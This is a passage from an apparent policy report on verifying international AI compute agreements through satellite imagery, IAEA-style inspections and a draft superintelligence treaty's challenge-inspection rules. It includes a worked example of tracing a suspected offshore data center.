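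None of the bilateral treaties described here is still in force. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. New START, the last successor to START I, expired in February 2026. China was never a party to any of them. States can still photograph one another from orbit, but a rival that builds a data center underground is not violating any commitment to keep it visible.

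### How nuclear inspectors use images

The IAEA has more experience than anyone else in combining satellite images with a right to enter sites. It checks states' declarations against the images, as Wasil and colleagues describe. If a site plan shows a warehouse where the image shows a building with a cooling system, the agency can ask the state for an explanation. Inspectors can also use the images to decide which buildings to visit and to see what may have changed since their last trip.

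Inspectors need legal authority to enter places that a state has not declared. Under a model agreement that the IAEA's board approved in 1997, they can request "complementary access" to look for undeclared nuclear material, and may interview the people who run a site. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines each of the agency's tools as a possible guide for verifying AI agreements.

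States also pass intelligence to the agency. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites the satellite images and documents that helped the agency investigate Iran's undeclared enrichment, and a demand for a special inspection in North Korea. In February 1993, the United States showed the agency's board satellite images of what appeared to be a disguised nuclear waste site in North Korea. The images persuaded the board to back the demand for access, but North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

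Syria allowed one visit to Al Kibar in June 2008, nine months after the bombing, and then refused further access. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor, and its board reported Syria to the UN Security Council, which took no action. The IAEA relied partly on uranium particles that inspectors had collected at the site. Inspectors looking for AI computing would have no such traces to collect, because chips leave no radioactive dust. If the owner removed the computers before the inspectors arrived, they would find a lot of cooling and power equipment but no proof of what the building had been used for.

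### What proposed AI agreements would add

The most detailed plan for using satellites in an AI treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants governments to halt work toward superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every mental task). Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. States would have 120 days to move every group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s into declared, monitored facilities. They would report the chips' location, type and quantity, and update the list at least every 90 days.

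The declaration rule would make a satellite detection much more useful. Images can't show what the chips at a site are doing, but a gigawatt site holds about 60,000 times as many chips as this draft allows to go undeclared, so an undeclared site would be a violation whatever its chips were used for. An inspector would only have to confirm that the chips were there.

The draft takes its language on satellites from the Cold War treaties. It defines national technical means to include thermal images, and forbids both interference with them and deliberate concealment that impedes them. It encourages but does not require states to look for dangerous AI work in countries outside the agreement. The new organization that would run the agreement would depend on its members for intelligence, because giving it its own capable spy service would be unprecedented. The draft also suggests that inspectors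 should be able to reach any declared site within 12 hours of an international airport, which would rule out sites in most of the open ocean.

Under the agreement, a state that suspected another of cheating could ask for an explanation. The accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the question and 5 days to answer it. The accuser could also request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Once the agreement's Executive Council approved the visit, the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. In the meantime, officials from another member state could search people and vehicles leaving the site. An owner could not truck away a gigawatt of chips in a day, because they fill about 10,000 racks that each weigh more than a tonne, but deleting the records of what the chips were used to train could take minutes.

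Approval is the weakest part of the procedure. The Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and a challenge inspection would need both to agree, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. The draft describes these inspections as modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty has nearly the opposite rule. Its challenge inspections go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes within 12 hours to stop them. Even with that rule, no state is publicly known to have requested one since the convention took effect in 1997.

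The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country. That is enough to visit all 11 or so candidates left by two independent image tests in the earlier search example. If the tests tended to make the same mistakes and left 200 candidates, visiting them all would take ten years. The draft elsewhere suggests sending inspectors to every aluminum smelter to check for disguised data centers, which would require a higher limit or a separate right of access.

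Harack and colleagues expect less from satellites. They assume developers will be able to spread training across many data centers with little loss of efficiency, so a treaty would have to cover small sites too. In their scheme, satellites and spies would reveal the broad shape of another state's computing and power infrastructure, making it risky for that state to leave a site off its declaration. Equipment attached to the chips or their networks would then check what the declared sites compute. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-center computing today but could after five years of serious effort.

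They also identify two ways following up a suspicion could cause harm. A state might demand a challenge inspection to get into a place that interests it for other reasons, such as a military base, so they advise governments not to put AI data centers beside sensitive facilities. An inspection could also reveal too much about the data center itself, but they are optimistic about this risk because a person walking through one learns little beyond the layout, the equipment and how it is connected.

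The other danger is that a state's questions can reveal what it knows. Harack and colleagues consider a system that would compare a state's declared power network with another state's estimates of it, without showing either side the other's data. A mismatch could point to an undeclared data center. But the inspecting state might learn more about the network than intended, and the inspected state might learn what foreign satellites had detected. For off-grid sites, the comparison would also have to include private power plants and fuel supplies.

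Governments have adopted none of these AI provisions. According to the draft, the United States and China agreed in 2024 to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons, but by early October 2026 their talks had not produced limits on data centers or a right to inspect them.

### Following one suspected site at sea

Suppose a company has moored a gas-powered data center 60 kilometers off the coast of a foreign country. The vessel flies the flag of a third country. In a Landsat image, the gigawatt of heat from its computers appears as a narrow warm streak, as in the earlier open-sea example.

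A streak in one image could be a natural boundary between two currents, but if it appears in the same place in three clear images, it probably has a fixed source. At one clear image every 24 days, the third arrives 48 days after the first. Archived images can show when the streak began. The investigation can stall early if nobody is looking at that stretch of sea, or if an analyst assumes the source is an ordinary gas platform.

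The observer then orders radar and sharp visible images, which might take ten days. The images show a hull 300 meters long with rows of exhaust stacks, and the observer finds no license or published position that matches it. A state with its own satellites can do this without telling anyone. A researcher has to rely on companies that may be unwilling to sell, and perhaps only one satellite available to them can take a sharp thermal image.

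The next step is to corroborate the detection with evidence that doesn't depend on the images. A gas-powered site of this size needs a large tanker about every two and a half weeks, so watching three deliveries takes about five weeks. If the tankers arrive full and leave empty, the site is burning gas rather than exporting it. A carbon dioxide measurement in sun glint could support that conclusion. This evidence wouldn't show whether the site runs AI chips or bitcoin miners. A rival state might settle that question with an informant or a purchase record, but it might be unwilling to reveal either.

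A rival state or treaty monitor that wants to ask about the vessel must first work out which government to ask. Under the law of the sea, a coastal state has authority over installations used for economic purposes within 200 nautical miles (370 kilometers) of its shore. A ship is mainly the responsibility of the country whose flag it flies, and lawyers could argue over whether a moored data center is an installation or a ship. The coastal state and the flag state might each say to ask the other. Both might be willing to help but know nothing, because the builder is in a third country. Asking also warns the owner, who could claim that the vessel is a bitcoin mine or start erasing records.

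The coastal state can send its own inspectors if it accepts that the vessel is an installation under its authority. Beyond 200 nautical miles, a foreign navy generally needs the flag state's permission to board, unless the ship has no nationality or one of a few other exceptions applies. US agreements with Panama, Liberia and other countries with large ship registries speed up permission to board vessels suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction. Those agreements do not cover AI chips, but governments could write similar ones for chips.

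With the draft AI agreement in force, the questions would take up to 5 days and access another day after approval. The whole process would take about 14 weeks, even if the Executive Council approved the inspection at once. By the draft's figures, 100,000 H100s could reach its limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than three hours, so the million H100s in a gigawatt site would need about 17 minutes. In 14 weeks, they could perform more than 8,000 times the limit. An investigation that begins with waste heat could still end a violation but not prevent one. To prevent one, an observer would have to notice the vessel in the shipyard, before it released any heat.

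The flag state might refuse to cooperate. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty could treat refusal itself as a violation, and that nuclear inspectors already tend to assume the worst about a state that won't cooperate. The draft agreement would let states respond to credible evidence with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage, seizure or a military strike. A mistaken identification would do the most harm at this stage, because states could act against a vessel that was only mining bitcoin.

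A rival state without a treaty would have fewer lawful options, but it could show commercial satellite images to the countries that export the vessel's gas and ask them to stop deliveries. If they did, the turbines would run out of fuel within weeks, and nobody would have to board the vessel. A fuel cutoff would not soon stop a reactor-powered vessel, which could run for years without refueling.
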